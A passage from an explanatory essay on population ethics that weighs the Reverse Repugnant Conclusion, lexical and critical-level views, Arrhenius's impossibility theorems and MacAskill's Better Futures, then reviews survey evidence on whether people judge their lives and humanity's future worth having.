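Nebel explains in *Totalism Without Repugnance* why the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion may be harder to accept than it looks. Some defenders of the total view make Parfit's original conclusion easier to accept by suggesting that even affluent Westerners have lives barely worth living. If so, a lousy life may be only slightly worse than theirs. The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion then implies that enough people with lives slightly worse than those of affluent Westerners would be worse than billions of people tortured all their lives.

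The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson say they can't see why the conclusion is repugnant. Mogensen adds only that his own argument gives people a new reason to agree with them.

### Ranking some goods above any amount of minor suffering

Another option is to keep the torture premise but reject the balancing principle. *Lexical total utilitarianism* does this by giving each life two welfare scores. The deep score measures how the life goes in what matters most, such as autonomy or meaning, and the minor score covers more trivial goods and bads. We total each score separately across the population and compare the deep totals first. The minor totals matter only if the deep totals are equal, just as the second letters of two words affect their alphabetical order only if the first letters match.

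With some illustrative numbers:

| | Deep score | Minor score |
|---|---|---|
| **Empty world** | 0 | 0 |
| **One flourishing life** | 10 | 5 |
| **One lousy life** | 0 | −2 |
| **One tortured life** | −50 | −20 |
| **A trillion flourishing lives, a billion trillion lousy ones** | 10 trillion | about −2 billion trillion |
| **A trillion flourishing lives, one tortured one** | 10 trillion minus 50 | about 5 trillion |

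Lousy lives never lower the deep total, so one tortured life is still worse than any number of them. But this also means that no number of lousy lives can make the flourishing future worse than nothing, so the second stage of Mogensen's derivation fails. Six flourishing lives are enough to outweigh one tortured life.

The drawback is that a single flourishing life makes up for any number of lousy ones. A world with one fulfilled poet and a billion trillion people whose lives are not quite worth living would be better than an empty world. Nebel finds this priority too extreme and proposes that a difference in deep scores should settle a comparison only if it is large enough. Smaller differences often leave two populations incomparable. For example, if we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or cure a vast number of mild headaches, Nebel thinks either choice may be permissible.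 But if we could spare the prisoner a year of torture, curing the headaches instead would be wrong.

This reply isn't available to anyone who thinks that all pleasures and pains belong on one scale. It also doesn't refute the view that some suffering can't be compensated. Someone could add a third score for extreme agony and rank it above the other two. The balancing principle would still be false, but no amount of autonomy or meaning could then make up for a tortured life. To defend the good future, one has to believe that the best things in life matter enough to weigh against the worst.

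The balancing principle also matters because most beings with welfare are small animals. A trout may leave 20,000 young and a cod a million or more, and nearly all of them die early. Mogensen suggests that if these very short lives are not worth living, many may be only barely not worth living. By the balancing principle, enough of them would outweigh any number of flourishing people, even if nobody were tortured. The animals in common-sense utopia suffer very little, but a life that lasts an hour and ends in slight pain could still fall below the zero level. On lexical total utilitarianism, no number of these lives could make such a future harmful.

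### Giving up a structural premise

Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Separability is a little easier to doubt, but without it, the value of having children now could depend on how happy people were thousands of years ago. Parfit objected to theories that imply this, writing that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

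Completeness is the most natural assumption to drop, since some populations may be incomparable. We then can't reduce the number of victims to one, because a tortured life that isn't worse than a million lousy lives may be incomparable with them. But we can still run the second stage with the original ten billion victims and conclude that no amount of happiness makes up for their suffering.

Mogensen cites an estimate that we should expect 10^28 future people, of whom ten billion would be only one in a billion billion. Without completeness, the other premises imply that a future with even one tortured life is not at least as good as no future, however many people flourish in it. Such a future need not be harmful, but it is worthless in the weak sense of being no better than no future.

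Some people may want to reject both the torture premise and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. They could say that once there are enough tortured and lousy lives, neither population is worse. Mogensen shows that if adding a life not worth living always makes things worse, they must also give up completeness. If they keep the balancing principle, transitivity and separability, they must also conclude that a future with enough tortured lives isn't better than no future at all.

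### The problem of the sharp step

Critics of the idea that some suffering can't be compensated often object that it requires an implausible threshold. *Against negative utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of scalding water that gradually cools until it is only a slight inconvenience. The idea seems to imply that at some temperature, the pain is worse than any amount of the pain caused by slightly cooler water.

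Magnus Vinding discusses a longer version in *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding 2020). Someone burns at 500 degrees Celsius for a day, then at 490 degrees for ten days, then at 480 degrees for a hundred, and so on down to 50 degrees for 10^45 days. If each stage is worse than the one before, enough mild discomfort seems to be worse than a day of burning. Vinding replies that the example confuses temperature with experience, because nobody who spent that long at 50 degrees would feel merely uncomfortable. He suggests placing the threshold at suffering so intense that the sufferer can't consent to it. Whether someone can consent depends on the person and on how long the pain lasts, and may be a matter of degree.

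*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding 2020) also uses a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz that allows a threshold without a sharp step. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but that one second is not. In the series from a stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torment, enough repetitions of each item would be worse than the next one, yet no number of stubbed toes is worse than the three seconds.

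This may work for moments within one life, but it doesn't help with Mogensen's argument about whole lives. Lives can be arranged in a series from tortured to lousy, each slightly better than the last. If one life at each level is at least as good as ten at the next, then after forty-five steps, separability and transitivity imply that one tortured life is at least as good as 10^45 lousy lives. The first stage of the derivation rules this out. The same is true for any number in place of ten so, given completeness, at some step one life must be worse than any number of slightly better lives.

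Vinding describes a way to avoid this, where the combined badness of mildly bad lives levels off as their number grows. But then how bad each such life is depends on how many others there are, which violates separability. Thornley finds a similar problem for good lives in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. If enough excellent lives are no worse than any number of mediocre ones, then either some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or a great many populations are incomparable.

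In *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding 2022), Vinding himself prefers to let comparisons be true to a degree. The claim that one state of suffering is worse than any amount of a slightly milder one might be true to degree 0.01, while the claim that agony is worse than any amount of mild discomfort is completely true. This removes the sharp step by no longer requiring a strict answer to every comparison.

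Lexical total utilitarianism has the same problem as uncompensable suffering, because it also accepts the torture premise. Only people who accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion avoid the difficulty altogether. The options are an implausible step somewhere in the series, comparisons without strict answers, or the claim that enough lousy lives are worse than billions of tortured ones. Careful people could easily choose differently among them.

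### Whether favouring extinction counts against the conclusion

Mogensen thinks the biggest problem with the view that no happiness can make up for some suffering is that it seems to make extinction desirable. The Center for Reducing Suffering questions whether this follows and whether it would be a problem. Happiness may be unable to make up for a tortured life, but other bad things, such as murdering people or frustrating their wish to live, may be comparably bad. A violent end to humanity could then be worse than its survival. This reply doesn't show that a good future would be better than everyone freely deciding to have no children, since nobody would be murdered.

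The Center thinks that such a peaceful extinction might not be bad, and that evolution may have biased us in favour of continued existence. Mogensen can reply that if a theory conflicts with the judgement that a happy future is better than none, that is evidence against the theory. But in reflective equilibrium, people's confidence in the torture premise and the balancing principle also counts.

It also matters what the world would be like without people. The Center points out that humanity might one day prevent extreme suffering among wild animals, or abolish suffering altogether. If some animals' lives are bad enough to count as tortured, a future with a trillion flourishing people and three tortured ones could contain fewer tortured lives than a world in which humans had died out, leaving nobody to look after the animals. Someone who believes that no happiness can make up for such suffering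 could then prefer the future with people, though not because of the trillion people's happiness.

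## A prosperous society that some theories rate below zero

The arguments so far for calling a good future harmful have all depended on something going wrong in it, even if only a stubbed toe or a lost chess match. Critical-level theories, by contrast, can imply that a society is worse than nothing even though nobody in it suffers and everyone has a life worth living. Most supporters of these theories think that happy people make the world better. The theories' supporters reach this result while trying to avoid a problem that comes from adding up happiness.

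### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its members' lifetime welfare:

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

Common-sense utopia does very well by this measure. If its hundred billion people each have a welfare of 80, they contribute 8,000 billion, and every later generation contributes the same amount.

The difficulty is that a larger population can make up for a lower quality of life. Ten billion people at welfare 80 have a total of 800 billion, but a trillion people at welfare 1 have 1,000 billion, so the second population is better. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the general claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit pictured people who never suffer but have nothing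 except muzak and potatoes. Arrhenius (2000) points out in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that a life can also be barely worth living because its ecstasies only just outweigh its agonies.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues 2021), 29 scholars, including MacAskill, agreed that a theory can imply it and still be adequate.

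### Subtracting a critical level

Others avoid it by subtracting a fixed amount, *c*, from each person's welfare before adding:

*V* = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)

The critical level, *c*, is the welfare at which an extra life leaves the world as good as before. Setting *c* to 0 gives the total view. If *c* is 5, the trillion people with muzak and potatoes have a value of −4,000 billion, and adding more of them makes the world worse.

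A positive critical level has other attractions. It favours long lives over short ones: with *c* at 5, one life with a welfare of 10 adds 5, while two lives half as long, with a welfare of 5 each, add nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that one can read the theory as the total view plus the claim that death is bad in itself, since each new life brings one more death. The theory also gives a mild version of the procreation asymmetry, because a life at +10 adds 5 and a life at −10 subtracts 15. According to Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson showed that critical-level theories, including the total view, are the only ones that satisfy separability and some standard technical axioms.

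Now imagine a society of ten billion long-lived people and a trillion short-lived minds:

| | Number | Welfare of each | Total view | Critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-lived people** | 10 billion | 80 | +800 billion | +750 billion |
| **Short-lived minds** | 1 trillion | 3 | +3,000 billion | −2,000 billion |
| **Whole society** | | | **+3,800 billion** | **−1,250 billion** |

With a critical level of 5, this society is worse than an empty world. It would be better than an empty world if the critical level were below about 3.76, or if the society had fewer than 375 billion short-lived minds.

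The short-lived minds can be as happy as anyone else while they exist. If a year of wonderful happiness is worth one unit, a wonderfully happy mind that runs for three years has a lifetime welfare of only 3. Moorhouse and MacAskill specify how many people are alive at any time in common-sense utopia and how happy they are, but not how long they live. The theory rates this utopia very highly if everyone lives to eighty, but below zero if everyone lives for only three years. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that, on a critical-level view, a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value.

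### Wild animals and brief copies

Even if the short lives of most wild animals are worth living, Mogensen thinks that nearly all of them fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A theory with such a critical level implies that the world would be better without almost all wild animals. Populations of land vertebrates have shrunk by an average of 28% in forty years, and on this theory the loss of those lives was in itself an improvement. Common-sense utopia has turned the Earth back into a natural paradise, and the wild animals living there could be its worst feature.

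Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson suggest a lower critical level for species whose members have little sense of their own past and future, and a critical level of zero for those that live only in the present. But if the critical level for ants is zero, enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any given number of flourishing humans. Anyone who adopted a critical level to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would then face a version of it involving ants.

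The economist Robin Hanson predicts the other source of short lives, an economy in which emulated minds, made by scanning human brains, do most of the work. These minds are easy to copy. Hanson expects them to make heavy use of "spurs", copies that exist only for the minutes or hours it takes to finish one task. Mogensen concludes that such a future looks like a moral catastrophe on critical-level theories.

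This depends on whether a spur is a separate person. If it is an episode in the life of the mind it was copied from, no new life has begun and there is nothing to subtract. Mogensen grants that personal identity becomes fuzzy here, but finds it plausible that spurs are individuals with very little lifetime welfare.

In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's book on the long-term future, Plant (2023) reports that uncertainty between moral theories leads MacAskill to a "low but positive critical level". Plant treats this as the total view for practical purposes. That seems right for lives like ours, but not for spurs. Even if the critical level is only 0.01, which is less than four days of wonderful happiness, an hour-long copy falls far below it, and about 8,100 such copies cancel out one splendid eighty-year life. A mind that made one copy a day would pass that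 number in 23 years.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

Suppose we have to add either the trillion minds at welfare 3 or ten billion people in torment, at welfare −100, to the ten billion long-lived people. With a critical level of 5, adding the minds lowers the value of the world by 2,000 billion and adding the people in torment lowers it by only 1,050 billion, so it is better to add the people in torment. Arrhenius uses the name "Sadistic Conclusion" for the implication that it can be better to add lives that are not worth living than lives that are.

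This theory also has a stronger implication, that however many people are suffering, and however badly, some population of people with lives worth living would be worse. For example, it ranks ten billion tortured lives at −1,000,000 above six million billion lives at 3.

A supporter can reply that both additions are bad, and that many small losses may add up to more than a few large ones. The philosopher Erik Carlson has doubted that the Sadistic Conclusion is so unacceptable. But the reply leaves unexplained why a life that is good for the person living it, and harms nobody, should be a loss.

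Arrhenius also describes a less gruesome problem, in which a childless couple each have a welfare of 2. If they had five children, family life would raise the couple's own welfare to 4, and the children would also have a welfare of 4, which makes their lives worth living. Yet the value of this population would fall from −6 to −7.

### Why every theory has an implication like this

Several philosophers have looked for a theory that avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population grows. Arrhenius tests this proposal on a world with one person at welfare 100. With one natural setting for how quickly that growth slows, adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the proposal still implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

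Theodore Sider tried ranking people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and counting each person's welfare for less than the last. If each person counts half as much as the one before, two people at 10 have a value of 15, but one at 12 and one at 7 have a value of 15.5, even though the second pair is less equal and has less total welfare. Sider rejected the theory for this reason.

Arrhenius proved that no theory that ranks all populations can avoid every such result. The proof is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that 80 is a very high level of welfare and that levels from 1 to 4 are barely above zero. Four of these five populations contain the same core of ten billion people at 80:

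| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| **All equal** | as many people as in Drab majority, all at 2 |
| **Drab majority** | the core, 100 more people at 80, a trillion at 1 |
| **One bad life** | the core, 100 more people at 80, one at −1 |
| **A few modest lives** | the core, 101 people at 4 |
| **Modest majority** | the core, a trillion and 100 people at 3 |

Modest majority is the society from the worked sum, with a hundred extra minds. Each population in the table seems at least as good as the one below it:

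- All equal has the same number of people as Drab majority, a higher average and no inequality.
- Drab majority adds a trillion lives worth living where One bad life adds a single life that is not. Preferring the second would be the Sadistic Conclusion.
- One bad life has one person who is slightly worse off than in A few modest lives, but a hundred who are enormously better off. If a hundred isn't enough, a larger number will do.
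- A few modest lives is at least as good as Modest majority if the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

The argument for the last comparison assumes that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Some core of very happy people is then at least as good as any number of people at 4, and we assume that ours is large enough. Raising the trillion in Modest majority to 4 and lowering the core to 4 would make everyone equally well off and raise the average, so the result should be at least as good as Modest majority. The core alone is at least as good as that result, and therefore at least as good as Modest majority, so adding the trillion to the core was not an improvement. Adding 101 people at 4 instead can hardly be worse than adding the trillion. If it were, adding a few people would be bad, but adding far more people who are worse off would be less bad.

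By this chain, All equal is at least as good as Modest majority. But the two have the same number of people, and everyone in Modest majority is better off than everyone in All equal, so Modest majority is better. These conclusions contradict each other, so every theory has to reject one of the comparisons. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. A critical level of 5 makes One bad life better than Drab majority. Sider's theory ranks Drab majority above All equal. Someone who thinks that no happiness can make up for a bad life will refuse to rank One bad life so high.

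One might accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, gives a theorem that uses a conclusion that is harder to accept. On the total view, a trillion minds at 3 together with ten billion people in torment at −100 total 2,000 billion, which beats the 800 billion for ten billion people at 80. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The 2011 theorem shows that no theory can satisfy both a condition that rules it out and four other conditions, including a much weaker ban on sadism.

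The later theorem holds even if some populations can't be compared, but it assumes that any level of welfare can be reached from any higher one in a finite number of slight steps. Lexical total utilitarianism rejects that assumption, which commits it to an abrupt step between minor goods and the ones that matter most.

MacAskill's newest theory, the Saturation View, developed with Christian Tarsney, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and the Very Repugnant Conclusion by making near-duplicates of an experience worth less and less. It has to give up separability and the principle that a large enough fixed benefit to some people always outweighs a slight loss to one. Its worst problem is what MacAskill calls "cheap suffering". If the world already contains enough suffering of some kind, adding more of it barely changes the world's value. In replies to critics, also titled *The Saturation View*,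 MacAskill doesn't claim that the theory beats the total view. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on Popper to object to the whole project of fitting a map of valuable experiences to a few people's intuitions.

The theorems weaken the obvious objection that critical-level theories have absurd implications, because rival theories have them too. They don't support critical levels either. Someone reasoning ideally would have to abandon at least one judgement that nearly everyone shares, and logic alone doesn't determine which. They could give up the judgement that a world of happy people is better than nothing, but doing so is neither necessary nor sufficient to escape the contradiction.

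### Far below the best, but well above nothing

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model for their weaker complaint, that one flaw could remove most of a pleasant future's possible value. In the model, a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A society that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average of 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03.

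Most of the loss in value comes from multiplying the factors. If each factor contributed an equal share instead, the same society would keep 78% of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the society to a person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression, which can spoil much of the rest. The comparison makes some interaction between the factors plausible, though not necessarily this much. Because a product of positive numbers is never negative, the model can show that a future is a tiny fraction as good as the best one, but not that it is worse than nothing.

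Their other argument concerns scale. On an *unbounded* view, a world's value has no limit. In the simplest version, value grows in proportion to the resources put to the best use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, in a single solar system, would achieve far less. On a *bounded* view, value has a ceiling, and a fairly small civilisation might get close to it.

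Moorhouse and MacAskill's summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, illustrates the disagreement with a choice between a certain common-sense utopia and a gamble. The gamble gives a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours the certain utopia, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken. On their scale the gamble is worth 0.1, so the utopia is the better choice only if it is worth more than that.

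In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. Someone who finds the three views equally likely could average these values to get 0.53, and would then choose the utopia. But averaging this way assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. They prefer methods on which more is at stake if the unbounded view is true, which can reverse the choice.

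### When a flaw takes the future below zero

A ceiling on value can put common-sense utopia close to the best future only if it applies to the difference that humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, anything humans add is a small change, and value is again roughly proportional to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that cap humanity's difference less plausible, partly because such views can rank one gamble above another even when the second is at least as likely to reach every level of total value.

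A bounded view's verdict also depends on how it combines good and bad things. Suppose it counts them separately and treats them alike, and that one star system full of flourishing people scores more than 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. One star system full of misery then subtracts more than 0.5. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars, with misery around just one, would score below 0.5 however well everyone else was doing.

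A small change turns this weaker complaint into the claim that the future is harmful. The change is to assume, as many people do, that the worst possible world is much worse than the best one is good. If it is ten times worse, the one miserable star system subtracts more than 5, and the whole civilisation scores below −4. Common-sense utopia avoids a negative score because it contains very little suffering, but a much larger and equally happy civilisation might not avoid one.

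Subtracting the bad from the good *before* applying the ceiling avoids the problem but creates another. If misery and happiness exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, the total would be zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would then make this universe more than half as good as the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny change could make so much difference.

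### Objections to the comparison with the best

People may turn down the 10% gamble because they are cautious, not because they think the utopia is worth more than a tenth of the best future. Pettigrew's example of a cautious rule, *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, gives a 10% chance a weight of only about 3%, so someone who follows it would still choose the utopia even if they thought it was 5% as good as the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill rule this out by assuming the standard axioms of expected utility, which build attitudes to risk into the measure of value. They also assume that any two prospects are comparable, which they call a "very substantive" assumption.

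Other critics ask what the comparison is for. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that the future would then be 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would gain 2% of the best possible value, since it adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future ideal if humanity survives would gain 72%. MacAskill concedes in the discussion under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument gets much weaker as the risk of catastrophe rises.

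*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the central argument surprisingly robust but thinks the series speculates too much about how the future will go. A reader who works on AI alignment and saw the essay's summary doubts that answering these questions would change what anyone should do now, since well-intentioned people could work them out later, once advanced AI was safely under control. MacAskill replies that the questions matter, but that the work is exploratory and it is still unclear how much anyone can do about them.

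Even on MacAskill's figures, the future that falls so far short is worth a tenth as much as the best one. The aim of the series is to improve futures that are already good. MacAskill places this work in roughly the same range of priority as preventing extinction, which would make little sense if the futures that survival allows were worth nothing.

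## What people say when asked whether life and humanity are worth it

Arrhenius's theorems imply that anyone who thinks hard enough about population ethics must give up a judgement that nearly everyone is presumed to share. Philosophers usually base that presumption on their own intuitions and those of their colleagues. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first systematic attempts to ask other people, and reports nine online experiments with 5,776 Americans.

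### How much misery people will accept in a world

In the first experiment, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some always extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest always extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants imagined that everyone divided their time between the two states, and they required almost the same percentage of happy time.

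A second experiment, with 356 people, varied how intense the happiness and suffering were. On average, participants wanted these percentages of happy people:

| | Mild suffering | Extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Extreme happiness** | 62% | 72% |
| **Mild happiness** | 65% | 82% |

Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. A third experiment therefore told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were both mild and equally intense, and that the inhabitants would consider an hour of each neutral overall. The average answer was still 62%, but the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants asked for no more than that. A large minority apparently weigh happiness and suffering equally, while most people give suffering extra weight.

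Common-sense utopia easily passes these tests, and so does a future in which one life in a thousand is miserable. The average participant in the first experiment would accept a world in which almost a quarter of people feel tortured. This is far from the view that no amount of happiness can make up for one tortured life, though a minority of participants might accept no torture at all.

People seem more demanding when they imagine creating the world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot study in which people wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. In an older pilot by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly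 intense pleasure. Everyone refused to push it, and all but one said no number of beneficiaries would be enough. The sample was very small, and participants may have refused because they were unwilling to hurt someone, not because they thought the result would be worse.

### Adding a happy person to an empty world

Benatar, Fehige and the defenders of the procreation asymmetry all deny that adding a happy person to an empty world makes it better. Caviola and colleagues asked 369 people to rate changes like this one from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding an extremely happy person to an empty world scored 5.6 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 2.4. When the world already contained ten billion people with neutral lives, the scores were 4.7 and 3.1. In both worlds, participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding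 the unhappy person was bad.

The economist Dean Spears found something similar when he asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of respondents thought the child's possible happiness and suffering were both relevant to the decision. Only 15% thought the suffering was relevant and the happiness wasn't.

If these results hold up, the asymmetry is less of a common-sense starting point than philosophers have assumed. Stijn Bruers, who reviewed the experiments for *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in them. He expects people's answers to depend on which populations they are choosing between, and thinks they may favour the asymmetry more when it helps them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, especially after reflection.

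The answers are also hard to reconcile. If adding a happy person improves a world as much as adding an equally unhappy person worsens it, then a world built one person at a time is better than nothing when it has 55 happy people for every 45 unhappy ones. Yet the average participant who judged such a world as a whole would have called it worse than nothing. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people use different standards for judging a change to a population and judging the population as a whole.

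Another 789 people compared civilisations that would last for millions of years with plenty of room and resources. Those who read about happy civilisations preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median ideal size was 1.5 million people, far below the hundred billion in common-sense utopia. Several participants mentioned crowding, although the instructions had ruled it out.

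For a civilisation in which everyone is *unhappy*, the median ideal size was 100 people. The researchers don't know why it wasn't zero. Perhaps people want humanity to exist even when nobody benefits from it, which would fit Frick's claim that humanity is valuable in itself.

### Whether extinction would be bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans considered human extinction bad. To find out why, they adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. People who care mostly about the deaths should see a bigger difference between the first and second outcomes than between the second and third, while those who care mostly about the lost future should see the reverse.

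In a British sample, only 23% of those who read this plain version chose the second difference. The figure was 77% in another group, who read that unless humanity died out, it would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness, which is close to common-sense utopia. In an American sample, the figures were 19% and 67%. Most people seem to think that losing a good future would be an enormous loss, but only once someone has described that future to them.

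The 77% leaves out 33 of the 248 people in the group. These 33 had not ranked the outcomes in the expected order, which put extinction last, so the researchers didn't ask them about the differences between them. Anyone who preferred extinction to utopia would be among those 33.

Another version of the question replaced killing with sterility, which is closer to Holtug's childless last generation, except that nobody chooses to be childless. In this version, 47% of the British participants and 29% of the Americans thought the second difference was bigger, but they had read nothing about how good the future would be.

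Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in two countries whether extinction would be bad, good or neither:

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 2022 (185 people)** | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| **China, 2023 (143 people)** | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| **United States, 2024 (251 people)** | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

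The last two columns don't clearly support what Torres calls equivalence and pro-extinctionist views, because the question didn't specify what sort of future humanity would lose. Someone who expects that future to be miserable could call extinction good and still welcome common-sense utopia. Some people who answered "bad" may also have objected only to the process of dying out, since most participants imagined a catastrophe involving great suffering. On average, though, participants thought that even painless extinction would be bad, and the loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly.

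### How people rate their own lives

These participants judged imaginary worlds or humanity as a whole. For the World Happiness Report, Gallup asks people in more than 140 countries to place their own lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. In the 2026 report, Finland has the highest national average, 7.8, according to Workplace Insight's *Finland is yet again the world's happiest country. UK and Canada slide*, and Afghanistan has the lowest, 1.4, according to Mappr.

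The ladder doesn't show how many lives are worth living, because it has no zero level. A woman on step 3 may be far from the best life she can imagine and still be very glad she was born. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* draws on studies that address this more directly. Some researchers asked people to rate their lives, while others asked where on such a scale a life stops having positive value. Combined, the answers put 5% to 10% of lives below that point, though different people answered the two questions.

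MacAskill also cites a survey of Americans. About 40% said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 16% said more suffering, and 44% said the two were about equal. Only 9% wished they had never been born. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% saw more suffering than happiness in their lives and yet did not wish they had never been born. They may value something besides the balance of happiness and suffering. Caviola and colleagues make the same point about Vincent van Gogh. He arguably suffered more than he enjoyed, but many people would call his life worth living because of what he achieved.

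Contestabile (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Human Condition*, assesses whether suffering predominates by comparing data on world happiness with the ratios of good to bad lives that Caviola and colleagues' participants wanted. The answer depends heavily on which ratio is used. If a tenth of all human lives are below zero, there are nine good lives for each bad one. That is well above the three to one that participants wanted in an existing world, but far below the hundred to one they wanted before pushing a button to create a new world.

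In another study in MacAskill's book, researchers interrupted people during the day and asked whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if this had no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for example, would suddenly find herself drinking it. On average, people would have skipped about 40% of their waking hours. The researchers weighed the skipped time against the rest and found a negative balance for about 12% of participants.

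The blog post *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022) takes the first figure to mean that almost six and a half hours of each day aren't worth experiencing. This may not follow, because people might skip a mildly pleasant train journey out of impatience to arrive, without thinking the journey is worse than nothing. Even if the skipped hours are worthless, a life with many of them can still be well worth living because of the others.

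### Benatar's case against trusting the answers

Benatar doesn't think such reports show that life is good. Apart from his asymmetry between pleasure and pain, he argues that human lives go very badly and that three psychological tendencies hide this from us:

- Optimism: we remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, expect the future to go better than it will, and tend to think we are happier than average.
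- Adaptation: when our circumstances get worse, we are unhappy for a while and then lower our expectations.
- Comparison: we judge our lives against other people's, so we overlook whatever is bad in everyone's.

He lists hunger, thirst, tiredness, a full bladder, and being too hot or too cold as examples of what we overlook, though they take up a surprising amount of an ordinary day. He also thinks evolution would favour optimists, because they are less likely to kill themselves and more likely to have children.

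There is good evidence that people partly adapt to very good and very bad events. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average, barely above the comparison group's 3.8. The accident victims averaged 3.0, which is above the middle of the scale but clearly below the comparison group, suggesting that adaptation is incomplete.

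The gap between Finland and Afghanistan suggests the same, because national averages should be much closer together if people everywhere adapted fully to their circumstances and compared themselves only with their neighbours. People also readily admit to feeling bad. According to Help Net Security's *Workplace stress in 2026 is still worse than before the pandemic* (2026), about 40% of employees worldwide told Gallup that they felt a lot of stress the day before, while 23% reported sadness and 22% anger.

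People are not optimistic about everything. In a 30-country survey for Ipsos' *Is Life Getting Better?* (2025), 55% thought people were happier fifty years ago and only 16% thought they are happier now. Benatar can answer that people may be pessimistic about the world and still overrate their own lives. The skipping study is harder for him to dismiss, because participants answered questions about their experiences as they happened, so there was little chance for memory to improve them.

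A bias towards overrating our lives also has to be large to support Benatar's conclusion. If everyone overrates their life by two steps on the ladder, the corrected average for Finns is about 5.8, which may or may not be above the zero level. Showing that lives are worse than people think isn't enough to show that they are bad. Benatar needs his list of discomforts for that, and adding up such a list is difficult without relying on somebody's judgement of how much each item matters.

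Evolution may have distorted that judgement too. Caviola and colleagues suggest that we evolved to give more weight to suffering than to happiness because missing a danger could kill our ancestors, while missing an opportunity rarely did. Anyone who distrusts our contentment because it evolved should therefore distrust our horror of pain for the same reason.

Most of these complaints would not apply in common-sense utopia, whose inhabitants really are wonderfully happy, as they say they are. One might still apply. Benatar observes that we consider death at ninety much less tragic than death at forty only because few people live far beyond ninety. By a better standard than the human one, both lives are too short. People who lived for a thousand years could still call their lives too short, and their knowledge and abilities too limited. But this shows only that their lives fall short of an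 ideal, and such lives can still be very good.

### How much authority people have over their own lives

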